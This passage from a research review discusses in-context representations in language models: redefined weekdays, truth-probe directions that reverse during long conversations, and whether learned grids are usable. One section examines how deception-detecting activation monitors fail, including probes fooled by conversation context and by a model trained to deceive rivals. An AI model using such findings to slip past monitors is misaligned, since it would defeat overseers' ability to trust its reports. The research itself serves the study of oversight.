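*Context Is King* concludes from this crossover that the map is "a computation, not a lookup", because a fixed table would give Monday the same successor in every prompt. The crossover does rule out a table in the model's weights that depends only on the day, but it doesn't rule out a lookup in the prompt. The prompt still lists the days in the imposed order, so an attention head could find the inserted day, "Thursday", in that list and copy the day after it, "Tuesday".

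This is how the induction circuits described earlier work. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* tested ablations only on a four-by-four grid, so it doesn't show that Gemma uses such a circuit for calendars. The patching result is what one would expect if Gemma did, but it shows only that the model combines the day's identity with the stated order, not how it does so.

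The researchers found the new ring at the end of the question, but they replaced the activation at the day's own name, where the days still have their usual order. So they didn't insert a point on the new ring. The inserted activation could just identify Thursday, and later steps could find what follows it in the prompt.

Qwen-9B's activations at the end of the question matched the usual order of days better than the imposed one (0.44 to 0.10), yet it answered with the next day in the imposed order in 89% of the patching trials. A model can therefore follow the rule by one step without a clear ring in the imposed order at that position. Across the eight models, the score for the imposed order correlated at 0.83 with accuracy on one-step questions. But more capable models could do better on both for unrelated reasons, and the paper acknowledges that the correlation isn't independent of scale.

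The ring at the end of the prompt might come from the answer. In Llama 3.1 8B with the ordinary calendar, Feucht and colleagues found information about the answer at the last token by layer 18, but could not reliably detect a ring there until layers 22 to 25. *Context Is King* measures its ring three quarters of the way through each model, which is also fairly late. But the answer can't be the only source of the imposed ring, because a weaker version appears when the prompt only mentions a day or puts it in a story.

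David and Fomin concede part of the objection, saying that their patching shows which information matters and at what depth, but not which geometric direction carries it. They also leave open whether the model builds a new arrangement of the weekdays or reconfigures the old one.

However, there is some evidence that geometry formed from context can at least be used to control answers. Wurgaft and colleagues steered a model's answers through the days in order by following the ordinary weekday curve, and the method also worked on a grid that existed only in the prompt. Nobody appears to have tried it on the redefined week. If moving along the imposed ring made the answers pass through Wednesday, Monday and Saturday in turn, that would considerably strengthen the case that the new geometry matters. It would be best to test an early layer as well, because Gupta and colleagues point out that changes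 near the output translate almost directly into changes in the scores for individual words.

### Several steps at once

A model with a usable map of the new week should be able to move several days along it. When the models had to respond immediately to questions of one to six steps, Gemma-31B answered 57% correctly and Qwen-27B 44%. Both were always right for one step, so their averages for two to six steps were lower, at about 48% and 33%, though still above the 14% expected by chance. With the usual order of days, both models stayed close to perfect at every distance.

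When the models had to write out each step, accuracy rose to 100% for Gemma and 99% for Qwen. When they could reason in their own way, Gemma scored 100% and Qwen 89%. All nine of Qwen's errors occurred when its answer reached the length limit while it was still working out whether to count the first item as zero or one.

This pattern fits repeated lookup well, and better than it fits movement around a ring. With lookup, the model searches the list once to find the next day, and writing that day down gives it a starting point for the next search. If the model could move around a ring, three steps would be a larger rotation of the same kind as one step. Lepori and colleagues report a similar gap between encoding a structure and using it when models learn the structure from examples.

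Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 92% of weekday questions with offsets of up to seven days by adding numbers, so good performance on the ordinary calendar doesn't require moving around a ring either. The model learned the usual number for each weekday in training, but in a redefined week it has to get the new numbers from the list. This could explain why several steps are difficult for even the larger models when they don't write them down.

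### Why a rule and examples gave different results

When Park and colleagues had a model learn a scrambled week from pairs of neighbouring days, the usual ring remained dominant. This appears to contradict the results above, but the two experiments differ in nearly every respect.

| | Order learned from examples | Order stated as a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Clearest result from | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma-31B |
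| Readout position | The days themselves, layer 21 of 32 | End of the question, three quarters of the way through |
| Measure | Principal components | RSA over all dimensions |
| Usual order | First two components | Near zero |
| New order | Third and fourth components | High score |

The most important difference is probably where the activations are read. Gupta and colleagues read them at the day's name and found that ordinary text moved all seven days together. Under the stated rule, Gemma-31B also keeps the usual order at that position. The usual arrangement there seems stable across quite different contexts.

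The experiments don't match exactly, though, because the model has to predict another day directly after "Monday" in a series of pairs but not in the middle of a question. The activation in the pairs has to identify the current day and also help predict its new neighbour, which may be why both rings were present.

The kind of instruction also matters. A rule that cancels the ordinary calendar gives the model a reason to ignore that calendar, while pairs such as "Monday Saturday" only add a relation. Keeping both orders is a sensible response to the pairs, since they are consistent with Tuesday following Monday.

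Model size may account for some of the difference, but the results for Llama 3.1 8B don't show that it responds only to examples. The model could score 0.08 under the rule and still have a small imposed ring alongside a larger usual one, which is roughly what Park and colleagues found. The layer may also matter. Zhou found information about the order of facts in this model at layer 15, while *Context Is King* took its measurements at layer 24.

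To separate these explanations, researchers would need to give the same model both kinds of prompt and measure it at both positions. Neither this experiment nor an independent replication of *Context Is King* appears to have been published, although David and Fomin have released their code and cached data.

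## When the "factual" direction reverses during a conversation

The experiments with redefined calendars tested only whether relations among concepts survive a change of context. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the direction claim, that a direction such as the one separating true from false statements keeps its meaning across conversations. It found that in Gemma 3 27B this direction could reverse within a few turns, but mostly for questions about the conversation's own topic.

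### Finding the direction

The researchers had a language model write yes/no questions with known answers, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", and then rewrite each one so that the opposite answer was correct. "Yes" was right half the time, so a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting that word. They gave Gemma each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the activation at the answer. Supplying the answers also let them measure how the model represents an answer it would never give.

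They then trained a linear probe on 90% of the general questions and kept the rest for testing. The probe gives each answer a score *φ*, which is positive on the factual side and negative on the other. The factuality margin adds up the differences for a set of questions:

margin = Σ [*φ*(question, correct answer) − *φ*(question, incorrect answer)]

Here is an example with invented scores for two questions. The correct answer to both is "No", at least according to the labels in the study. (Qualia are subjective conscious experiences.)

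| Question | When asked | Score for "No" | Score for "Yes" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can sound travel through a vacuum? | Before the conversation | 3 | −2 | 5 |
| Can sound travel through a vacuum? | After it | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| Do you experience qualia? | Before the conversation | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Do you experience qualia? | After it | −2 | 1 | −3 |

The combined margin for both questions falls from 7 to 1. It stays positive even though the second question has reversed, so the researchers calculated separate margins for general questions and questions on the topic. The margin also doesn't change when both answers' scores shift by the same amount. For example, subtracting 4 from every score would put all the answers on the non-factual side and leave the margin unchanged. A milder shift of this kind occurred in one of the conversations they tested.

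### Opposite day

The first probe used only questions with no conversation before them. The researchers applied it after a short prompt in which the user announced it was "opposite day" and the assistant answered two questions falsely. The gap between factual and non-factual answers shrank after the announcement, then reversed after the two false answers. A direction for ethical and unethical answers reversed too. Gemma also followed the instruction, and its accuracy on general questions fell from 99.0% to 11.8%.

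Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the probe had learned to detect the answer the model was supposed to give. In an ordinary chat this is also the true answer, so the training questions couldn't distinguish the two. They added opposite-day versions of the general questions to the training set, still labelled by the facts. A probe that followed the expected answer would now get the opposite-day examples wrong, so training favours a direction that works in both situations. They used this more robust probe for the main experiments.

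### What reversed and what didn't

In the main experiments, the researchers replayed two conversations to Gemma as if it had taken part in them. One was a published conversation with another model about whether that model was conscious. In the other, an AI described the spiritual power of chakras (energy centres of the body in some religious traditions) and ended up calling itself a god. The table shows how often Gemma then answered correctly.

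| Questions about | No conversation | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

The probe's scores changed in a similar way. For general questions, the margin stayed positive throughout both conversations. For questions on the topic, it became negative, so false answers scored as more factual than true ones, even though the facts hadn't changed in either conversation.

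The chakras result is easier to interpret than the consciousness result, because people disagree about whether a language model could be conscious and some would dispute the labels. The choice of layer may also have made the general questions look more stable, because the researchers chose it partly by how well the probe still classified held-out general questions after the conversation. They didn't select for the reversal, though, and much the same pattern appeared at other layers wherever the probe worked at all, from about layer 24 onwards.

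A probe trained without the opposite-day examples gave similar results in both conversations. So these examples fixed the problem they were designed for, but did little to prevent the reversal on the topic of a long conversation.

### Live conversations, arguments and stories

The reversal may have occurred because Gemma was reacting to a script it wouldn't have written. The researchers therefore repeated the consciousness conversation with Gemma writing its own replies, and changed the user's messages only where those replies made it necessary. The topic questions reversed in much the same way, so the change occurs whether or not Gemma produces the claims itself.

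They also replayed an argument between two AI systems, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it. After a few turns, the margin for questions about consciousness went back and forth with the side Gemma was playing. Both sides' earlier messages remained in the prompt throughout, so the accumulated content alone can't explain the alternation.

A single exchange at the end of the chakras conversation also shifted the margin. The user told the model that it was being evaluated and asked it to report any problems with its responses, and the scripted reply criticised those responses. The margin for chakra questions rose substantially but stayed below zero. The margin for general questions unexpectedly fell, although Gemma still answered 94.8% of them correctly. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that playing a self-critic may make the model less confident in later answers, but they haven't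 tested this.

Stories had much less effect than conversations. After a user requested a story about a civilisation inside the sun and Gemma apparently wrote it, Gemma's representations of the relevant facts barely changed. A story about a conscious language model named Gemma shifted them somewhat more. This suggests that making strange claims in the assistant's voice matters more than having them in the prompt. But the stories and conversations also differed in wording and content, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fiction. A better test would put identically worded claims in a story and in the assistant's replies.

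The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 showed a similar but weaker reversal, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change, possibly because it is worse at using a long context. Qwen3 14B reproduced the opposite-day reversal, but the researchers couldn't use it to test the long conversations properly. It answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly with no conversation, so there was no reliable separation to reverse. The evidence for reversal in natural conversations therefore comes from one family of models and a few conversations.

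### Did the model's belief change?

The most literal interpretation is that the conversation changed Gemma's beliefs about chakras. Language models do change the positions they express. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models the same questions before and after the models debated, read or did research. GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated beliefs about moral dilemmas and safety questions after ten rounds of debate, and 72.7% when another model tried to persuade it. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its positions just from reading texts about politics.

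Geng and colleagues also gave the models tasks in which choosing a tool implied taking a position. After debate, GPT-5's choices changed in 40.6% of cases, less often than its stated beliefs. Claude 4 Sonnet's choices changed more often than its stated beliefs, at 40.0% compared with 24.9%. These results show that more than the wording of the answers changes, but they also make it hard to treat either measure as directly showing one underlying belief. The researchers define belief by what a model outputs and leave its internal representations to future work.

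The experiments with Gemma provide some of that internal evidence, since its activations changed along with its answers. But the argument between two AI systems is hard to explain as a change of belief. Gemma would have to switch between believing that it was conscious and believing that it wasn't with every message, and a settled belief shouldn't depend on which speaker's turn it is.

Bayesian accounts use "belief" in a less demanding sense. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat a prompt as evidence about a hidden concept, such as the kind of person who is answering. They gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 questions with answers that fitted a persona, such as someone who believes life has no meaning, and measured how likely its next answer was to fit as well. They also steered the model with vectors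 of different strengths. Their formula for the log odds that the persona applies is

log odds = *b* + *γN*^(1−*α*) + *am*

Here *b* is the starting log odds, *N* is the number of examples and *m* is the strength of steering. The other letters are constants fitted to the model's behaviour. Suppose *b* = −4, *γ* = 0.5 and *α* = 0.5. Without steering, the log odds reach zero after 64 examples, because 0.5 × √64 = 4. If steering adds 1 to the log odds, they reach zero after 36. A probability changes fastest around 50%, where the log odds are zero, so behaviour can change little over many examples and then quite suddenly. The formula's predictions for held-out steering strengths had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities.

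If Gemma handles conversations in a similar way, a few messages could be enough to switch it from one set of answers to another. But the belief in this formula is about who is speaking, so it doesn't imply that the model accepts the speaker's claims. In this sense, it is hard to tell whether the model has changed its belief or taken on a role.

### Is the model playing a role?

Lampinen and colleagues favour the role-play explanation, in which the model gives answers that suit the character it is playing and its representations change to match. This fits the alternating argument, the partial recovery after self-criticism and the weak effect of stories. A change of character should also affect answers about the speaker more than answers about general facts, such as whether sound travels in a vacuum, and Gemma's results fit this pattern. After the conversation in which the AI called itself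 a god, Gemma's accuracy on questions about the model's identity fell from 90.0% to 63.3%, while its accuracy on general facts fell by only four points.

The similar results for live and replayed conversations are weaker evidence for this interpretation than they might seem. They show that the "factual" direction can reverse even when the model didn't write the text, but a model could also change its beliefs by reading, as Grok 4 might have done.

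There is a plausible reason for a model to learn a direction that depends on the speaker. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. In a collection of news articles, annotators had marked about 2% of events as definitely not having happened. Two events from the same article were both marked this way about twice as often as chance would predict. A model that detects one falsehood can therefore better predict the rest of the text.

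To test whether this is enough to create a truth direction, the researchers trained a one-layer model on pairs of made-up facts. In 99% of the pairs both facts were correct, and in the rest both were random. The model memorised the facts within about 1,000 training batches. A direction separating true from false pairs appeared only after about 7,500 batches, and the model then became less confident in its stored answer to the second fact whenever the first was false. In a simplified version of the model, the signal arises because the stored and stated values largely cancel when they agree and leave a larger remainder when they differ.

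A similar effect occurs in Llama 3 8B. When false sentences about people's languages came before a question of the same kind, the correct answer was 4.55 times less probable than after true sentences. Steering the model's activations from the "false" average towards the "true" average tended to raise the probability again. So a direction that separates true from false statements can affect answers, and it may partly represent how reliable the surrounding text is.

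However, this mechanism can't fully explain the reversal in Gemma. A single signal that the text is unreliable should also have affected the general questions, but these did not reverse. A false context also makes the one-layer model's predictions less certain, whereas Gemma came to favour the false answers. Gemma would need a more specific signal, such as a record of what the speaker claims about each topic.

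### Did the probe ever measure truth?

Perhaps the direction always represented something else that happened to match truth in the training questions. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann tested this possibility on an older Llama model with 33 billion parameters. They trained probes on six sets of mostly affirmative statements. The probes were then 81 to 83% accurate on scientific facts such as "The earth orbits the sun", but only 37 to 41% on negated ones such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". After further training that included the affirmative versions of these facts and negated statements about companies, accuracy on the negated facts was still only 53 to 60%.

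Levinstein and Herrmann argue that adding more data can't fully solve the problem. People can only train a probe on statements they can label with confidence, and in those statements truth nearly coincides with other properties, such as being commonly believed or appearing in textbooks. A probe that tracked any of these properties instead of truth would still be accurate on those statements.

Unsupervised methods have a related weakness. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) looks for a direction without labels, requiring only that the probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to about 1 and aren't both near one half. But the probabilities for "true and commonly believed" and its negation also add up to 1. Levinstein and Herrmann's CCS probes met the requirements almost perfectly but classified only 50 to 57% of statements correctly, because they had mostly learned to detect the word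 "not".

Training the probe without labels, using CCS, made it less robust. Lampinen and colleagues ran CCS on Gemma 100 times and kept the 70 runs whose probes classified at least 90% of held-out general questions correctly without a conversation. After a long conversation, many of these probes did worse than chance even on general questions, and they were often at or below chance on questions about the conversation's topic.

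The opposite-day result shows that the first probe was at least partly tracking the expected answer. The later probe could still have been tracking what is true according to the speaker. On opposite day, the user asks for the opposite of the "real answer", so everyone in the conversation still accepts the ordinary facts. In the chakras conversation, the speaker presents false claims as true. Neither the plain questions nor the opposite-day versions in the training set include such a speaker, so a probe trained on them could track either what is true or what the speaker treats as true. On this interpretation, the direction kept its meaning but the researchers mislabelled it, much as a direction labelled "black" in Othello-GPT would appear to reverse at every turn.

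A genuine representation of truth can sometimes be wrong, so the reversal doesn't prove that the probe was mislabelled. Levinstein and Herrmann adopt three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property: it must carry information about the property, the model must use it, and it must be able to misrepresent the property. Gemma's direction carries information about the truth in ordinary contexts, and the reversal might be a misrepresentation. It is unknown whether Gemma uses the direction. The researchers read the activation after supplying the answer, so they couldn't test whether it had helped to produce that answer.

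The choice of layer can also create a false reversal. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The probes misclassified almost all negated sentences in layers 4 to 10 but classified them well in the middle layers. This early-layer error is unlikely to explain the results for Gemma, which persisted through the later layers.

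Other evidence suggests that context changes a truth direction by varying amounts. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, had four models write text supporting or refuting a claim, with and without a relevant passage. For each claim, they subtracted the activation before a false completion from the activation before a true one. They did this with and without the passage, then measured the angle between the two differences. The angle was close to 90 degrees in the early layers and fell sharply in the middle ones, though never to zero. It was larger when the passage contradicted what the model had learned in training, and for three of the models it then grew again in the later layers. A direction that has turned partway may still classify most statements correctly, so accurate classification in one context doesn't show that the direction has kept exactly the same meaning.

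### Steering with opposite effects

To test whether an intervention's effect depends on context, Lampinen and colleagues trained another probe at the token before the answer. Steering along the probe's direction made Gemma more likely to say "Yes" to chakra questions with no earlier conversation. After the chakras conversation, the same intervention made it more likely to say "No". For consciousness questions, the effect was similar before and after the conversation.

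This conflicts with the formula that Bigelow and colleagues propose, at least for the chakra questions. In the formula, steering adds the same amount, *am*, to the log odds whatever the prompt contains. Its effect on the probability can be small when the model is already nearly certain, but the effect can't change direction. The formula also assumes that the steering vector is a pure direction for one concept, and the conflict may arise because the "Yes" vector in Gemma isn't. Bigelow and colleagues also found that their results stopped following the formula when steering was too strong, and that steering had no clear effect in some models.

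The steering experiment shows that an intervention developed on short questions can have the opposite of its intended effect in a long conversation. The experiment doesn't explain why the factual direction reverses, because the researchers used a different direction at a different token.

### What this means for monitoring

Some researchers hope to use truth probes to detect deception. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (2026) describes this as looking for statements that a model outputs but internally represents as false. A monitor could read the model's activations during a conversation and flag any answer that falls on the non-factual side.

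With Gemma's factual direction, such a monitor would tend to accept false answers about chakras and flag true ones after the chakras conversation. Testing it on general facts during the same conversation wouldn't reveal the problem, because the direction still separates true from false answers to those questions. Developers would need questions with known answers on the topic itself, and those are hardest to get on subjects where people most need a monitor. If the direction tracks what the speaker treats as true, the monitor might still detect a character who is lying, but not one who is sincerely wrong.

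Better training data can help prevent reversals. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examines truth probes that Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark published in 2023, comparing them with classifiers that use only the wording of each statement. Probes trained on both "larger than" and "smaller than" statements were 97% accurate on Spanish-English translations, while the wording classifiers were 49% accurate. But probes trained on one kind of comparison and tested on the other were 7% accurate for a model with 13 billion weights and 55% accurate for one with 70 billion. An accuracy of 7% is an almost complete reversal, and it occurred without a conversation. The probes learned something more general than wording, but only when the training set included statements that ruled out the wrong interpretation.

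Another approach is to vary the style of the training text. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) trains probes for Gemma 3 on plain text plus four styles, including pirate talk and poetry, and tests them on four others, such as slang and sarcasm. This should help if a probe has learned superficial features of honest writing, but it doesn't address the problem in the chakras conversation, where the speaker's claims changed as well as the style.

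*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) comes closest to separating truth from the answer a situation calls for. In a simple game, models had to report a secret value of 0 or 1 truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true value and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be detecting either. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

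The experiment scored probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance. In a version of Gemma 2 9B trained with rewards for deceiving rivals, the probe trained on ally conversations scored 0.006 for the true value when the model spoke to a rival. It therefore scored 0.994 for the required answer, since with a rival the two are opposites. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation, with the true value as the label, scored 1.000, so the reversed score didn't mean that the model no longer represented the true value.

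The experiment also showed that retraining the probe for each prompt can make comparisons between prompts misleading. When Jayabahu trained a new probe for each of 14 prompts in Llama 3.1 8B, the scores with rivals ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe, trained on one other prompt and used without retraining, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14, so much of the apparent effect of the prompts came from retraining. Retraining can't explain the reversal within Gemma's conversations, because Lampinen and colleagues used the same probe throughout.

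Monitoring the game is much easier than monitoring a real conversation. The prompt states the secret value, so the successful probe may only be reading a copy of it. In versions where the model had to infer the value, no model deceived reliably. The successful probe also had about twice as many training examples, including labelled examples of deception. A comparable test for the chakras conversation would be to train a probe on many conversations in which speakers sincerely make false claims, with answers labelled by the facts, and then test it on an unfamiliar topic. If it succeeded, the original reversal would look more like a labelling problem than a loss of information about what is true.

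Broader tests of lie detectors aren't encouraging so far. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) compared four detectors on prompted lies in 31 models and on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs. Cooney verified those beliefs from the models' written reasoning. All four detectors caught prompted lies better in more capable models. On the models with hidden beliefs, the two activation probes and a classifier based on output probabilities did much worse. The fourth detector, which read the written reasoning, remained strong, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but it had an advantage because the verification favoured beliefs that show up in that reasoning. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

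## Whether the model can use a structure it has formed from context

Lepori and colleagues call a representation inert if it doesn't affect the model's response. A probe may be able to read the rings and grids that a prompt creates even if they are inert. A representation is usable if it affects the model's answers in a task other than the one that formed it. For example, the grid that forms during a random walk might help the model continue the walk but be inert when the user asks a different question about the same words.

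### One walk in two places

Lepori and colleagues tested four open models: OLMo 2 13B and three sizes of Gemma 3. The models read either a random walk over a grid of 16 or 25 unrelated words, or random pairs of neighbours from a line of the same number of words. The researchers tried 1,000 random placements of the words for each arrangement.

The models reliably named a valid next word when the walk was already in their own reply and they only had to continue it, but did poorly when the walk was in the user's message and they had to reply with a valid next word. The layout formed about equally well in both versions, if anything slightly better in the user's message, so a weaker layout can't explain the difference. Extending the context to 1,500 tokens didn't help.

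An induction circuit, the copying mechanism described earlier, could produce this difference without any map. In the model's own reply, the last token is the current word, so the circuit can start copying immediately. After a user's message, the last tokens are formatting markers that open the model's turn, so the model has to recover the word on which the walk stopped before it can look for that word's neighbours. The models may therefore have succeeded in the first version without using the layout, and failed in the second because of the extra lookup. Lepori and colleagues inferred from the poor answers that the layout was inert. They didn't alter any activations, so they didn't test the causal part of their definition.

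### Applying a rule to the learned grid

Their second task, adaptive world modeling, is harder to solve by copying. After the walk, the prompt gives pairs of words that follow a rule, such as a word and the word two rows below it, and the model must then give the partner of a new word. Words two rows apart never appear next to each other in the walk, so the model has to work out their relation from other pairs. The researchers usually gave ten example pairs, but only six for the two-step rule on the four-by-four grid, because that grid has just eight such pairs.

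With a one-step rule, the answer appears next to the query word in the prompt, so a naive strategy is to pick a neighbour at random. On a line of 16 words, 15 have a word below them. The first of these has one neighbour and the other 14 have two, so the strategy scores (1 + 14 × ½)/15, or 53.3%. It scores 52.1% on the line of 25 words, 33.3% on the four-by-four grid and 31.2% on the five-by-five grid.

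All four open models struggled. Lepori and colleagues single out the four-by-four grid as a case of non-trivial performance, with an accuracy of about 40% for both the one-step and two-step rules. For one step, that is only a little better than picking a neighbour at random. For two steps, a random choice among all 16 words would be right 6% of the time, but a model could score 33% without any knowledge of the grid by ruling out the words already used and guessing among the rest. The rule always leads from the top two rows to the bottom two, so no word appears twice in the pairs. The six examples and the query therefore use up 13 words, leaving three possible answers.

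The models could follow the rule itself. When the prompt listed the position of every word, accuracy was usually much higher, and some models scored above 75% on the four-by-four grid for both rules. They mainly had trouble working out the positions from the walk.

Lepori and colleagues also measured the layout at the words in the example pairs, where the model would need it. By normalised Dirichlet energy, these words matched the grid less well than they did during the walk. The researchers take this as evidence that the model doesn't carry the layout over to the new task. However, the layout would also weaken if it were a by-product of the model mixing each word's representation with that of the previous word. During the walk, the previous word is a neighbour on the grid, but in a two-step example it is two rows away.

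### Reasoning models on the same task

Models that write out long reasoning before they answer can also use the structure by putting it into words. Lepori and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 on 1,500-token walks, or 1,500 pairs for lines. Some did much better than the open models on lines, but accuracy collapsed on grids.

Grids require more work than lines. On a line, at most two words are two steps from a given word. The centre word of a five-by-five grid has eight words two steps away, four in a straight line and four diagonally. The walk doesn't label directions, so a model has to separate the two kinds indirectly, for example by noticing that the centre word shares one neighbour with each straight-line word and two with each diagonal word. It then has to use the example pairs to find out which straight-line direction counts as "down". Naming a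 valid next word requires none of this, and every reasoning model except Gemini 2.5 Flash did that well, especially on grids.

To find the source of the errors, the researchers gave the Gemini models the coordinates, and accuracy rose to the maximum. They also asked the models to describe the structure behind a walk. The grading accepted any answer that mentioned the correct grid, regardless of where it placed the words, and the models often but not always recognised a grid of the right size. When the researchers told the reasoning models the size of the grid and that the examples related one position to another, the models did better on the main task but still made errors. The main difficulty was therefore reconstructing the grid in a form the models could use.

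Written reasoning didn't always help. Limiting Gemini 2.5 Pro to 128 tokens of reasoning often lowered its accuracy. Turning reasoning off in Flash had mixed effects but in many cases raised accuracy considerably, particularly for naming the next word on a line. Lepori and colleagues speculate that without written reasoning, which could be faulty, Flash relied on the layout in its activations. When naming the next word, it could also have gone back to copying.

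All four reasoning models date from 2025, and later models may score higher. Researchers outside the companies can't read these models' activations, so it's unclear whether a layout contributed to the models' successes on lines.

### Demonstrations from other grids

Small open models can do better on the two-step task when the prompt includes complete demonstrations. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) put up to 32 demonstrations before the question. Each had its own walk, example pairs and answer, and each placed the words differently, so the model couldn't reuse the demonstrations' answers. Accuracy improved in nine models from seven families. In the three Qwen3 models they studied most closely, it improved on all five graph shapes, with diminishing gains as they added demonstrations. Demonstrations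 helped even when their graph had a different shape from the one in the question.

Lepori and colleagues had tried something similar without success. They gave three solved rounds, each with a walk of 500 words, and kept every word in the same place throughout. Matsutani and colleagues used different models and walks of only 48 to 80 words. Their scoring was also more lenient, since it counted the highest-ranked word on the graph as the answer even if the model ranked something else higher. Any of these differences might explain the better result.

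The demonstrations didn't make the layout clearer. A probe identified neighbouring words about as well without demonstrations as with them, and the Dirichlet energy hardly changed. But the layout moved to different directions in activation space. Probes trained on prompts with demonstrations couldn't recover the layout from prompts without them.

The researchers also report that the average activation moved almost at right angles to the plane containing the layout. That result means little by itself, because a random direction would also be nearly at right angles to the plane. The probes' failure is better evidence, because they use only the differences between words. Those differences don't change if all the words shift together, so the layout must also have turned. Here the relations claim held, but the direction claim failed.

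To test whether the models used the layout, Matsutani and colleagues trained a probe, removed the differences between words in the directions it had found, and repeated the process 20 times. As a control, they made changes of the same size in random directions. The difference between the effects of the targeted and random changes on the probability of the correct answer was larger with demonstrations than without them. This is direct evidence that a layout formed by a walk can contribute to another task.

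The researchers acknowledge two limits to this evidence. First, the directions they removed may also help the model tell the words apart, and the random directions don't control for other information the task requires. Second, demonstrations can teach shortcuts such as elimination, so part of the gain in accuracy may be unrelated to the layout.

Demonstrations may help because of the order of the text. Without them, the model processes the walk before it reaches the example pairs, so the activations at the walk can't reflect the task. With demonstrations, the model has already seen the task several times before the final walk, so it can represent the words in a form that suits the coming question. Two other measurements fit this explanation. With more demonstrations, the words in the final example pairs matched the grid more closely, and the last token attended more to the walk and less to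 the pairs.

Demonstrations also improved performance on Othello, web tasks and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from examples. These gains are weaker evidence about layouts, because demonstrations can help with such tasks in many ways. The ARC-AGI score was the share of correctly coloured cells, and copying the input grid would score 51% on the first version and 57% on the second.

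### A subspace that carries concepts

The causal evidence is stronger when the context supplies only the task and the model already knows the relations. In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 70B examples that matched descriptions with words, then a new description such as "Earth's natural satellite", for which the answer is "moon". The model gave the exact word 75% of the time after one example and 88% after 24.

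The researchers looked for a subspace, a limited set of directions, in which the concepts kept the same arrangement from the middle layers to the late ones. This subspace appeared at around layers 36 to 40 of 80. With more examples, the arrangement also became more similar across different sets of examples.

Next, they corrupted part of the prompt and restored only the part of the activation that lay in the subspace. At the best layers, this recovered 91% of the lost log probability when they had corrupted the descriptions in the examples, 88% for the example answers and 98% for the question. Removing the subspace at the most sensitive layers reduced the correct word's probability to less than 37% of its original value (a drop of more than 1 in log probability). The model could still often answer, so it must have other ways to produce the word.

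The researchers also moved information between contexts by taking the difference between two concepts' activations under one set of examples, rotating it to fit the subspace for a second set, and adding it to an activation from the second set. At layer 44, this changed the log ratio of the two words' probabilities by 17.1, nearly as much as adding a difference taken from the second set itself.

So the model can use the same relations among concepts after different sets of examples. But during training it had already learned most of what connects the moon with planets and satellites, and both sets of examples posed the same task. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the model can use pretrained structure than that it can use a grid that exists only in the prompt.

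A subspace chosen for its large, consistent variation may also contain most of the useful activation, so restoring it could be close to restoring everything. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) provides some evidence that a much smaller part can be enough. In that paper, restoring 68 to 73 of 4,096 dimensions recovered 78.8% of the accuracy lost to corruption, while restoring all the other dimensions recovered none.

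*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) compares sessions in which models inferred a hidden context with sessions in which they didn't. Before each new stimulus, a classifier for the hidden context, trained on some conditions and tested on others, scored 0.818 in sessions with inference and 0.762 in sessions without it. The difference is modest, and this correlation doesn't show that the clearer representation caused the better inference.

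### A planning puzzle with disguised actions

A model's representations can also change while it writes its reasoning. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) studied this in QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team. They used BlocksWorld, a puzzle in which the model rearranges stacks of blocks with four actions: pick up, put down, stack and unstack. A disguised version keeps the same rules but replaces these names with unrelated words, such as "attack", "succumb", "overcome" and "feast". The prompt states what each action requires and what it changes, so the model has to use these rules and ignore the words' usual meanings.

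| Model | Ordinary names | Disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 96% | 35% |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 92% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 21% | 0% |

QwQ wrote about 16,000 tokens per disguised puzzle. Its accuracy depended on the names, ranging from 5% with gardening terms to 48% with words such as "banish" and "entangle". It reached 65% with random strings, but only because it recognised the puzzle as BlocksWorld. Kharlapenko and colleagues suggest that names which belong together are harder to separate from their ordinary meanings. Their extra tests fit this only loosely, since accuracy was 27% with cooking terms and just 29% with invented words, which have no ordinary meaning to overcome.

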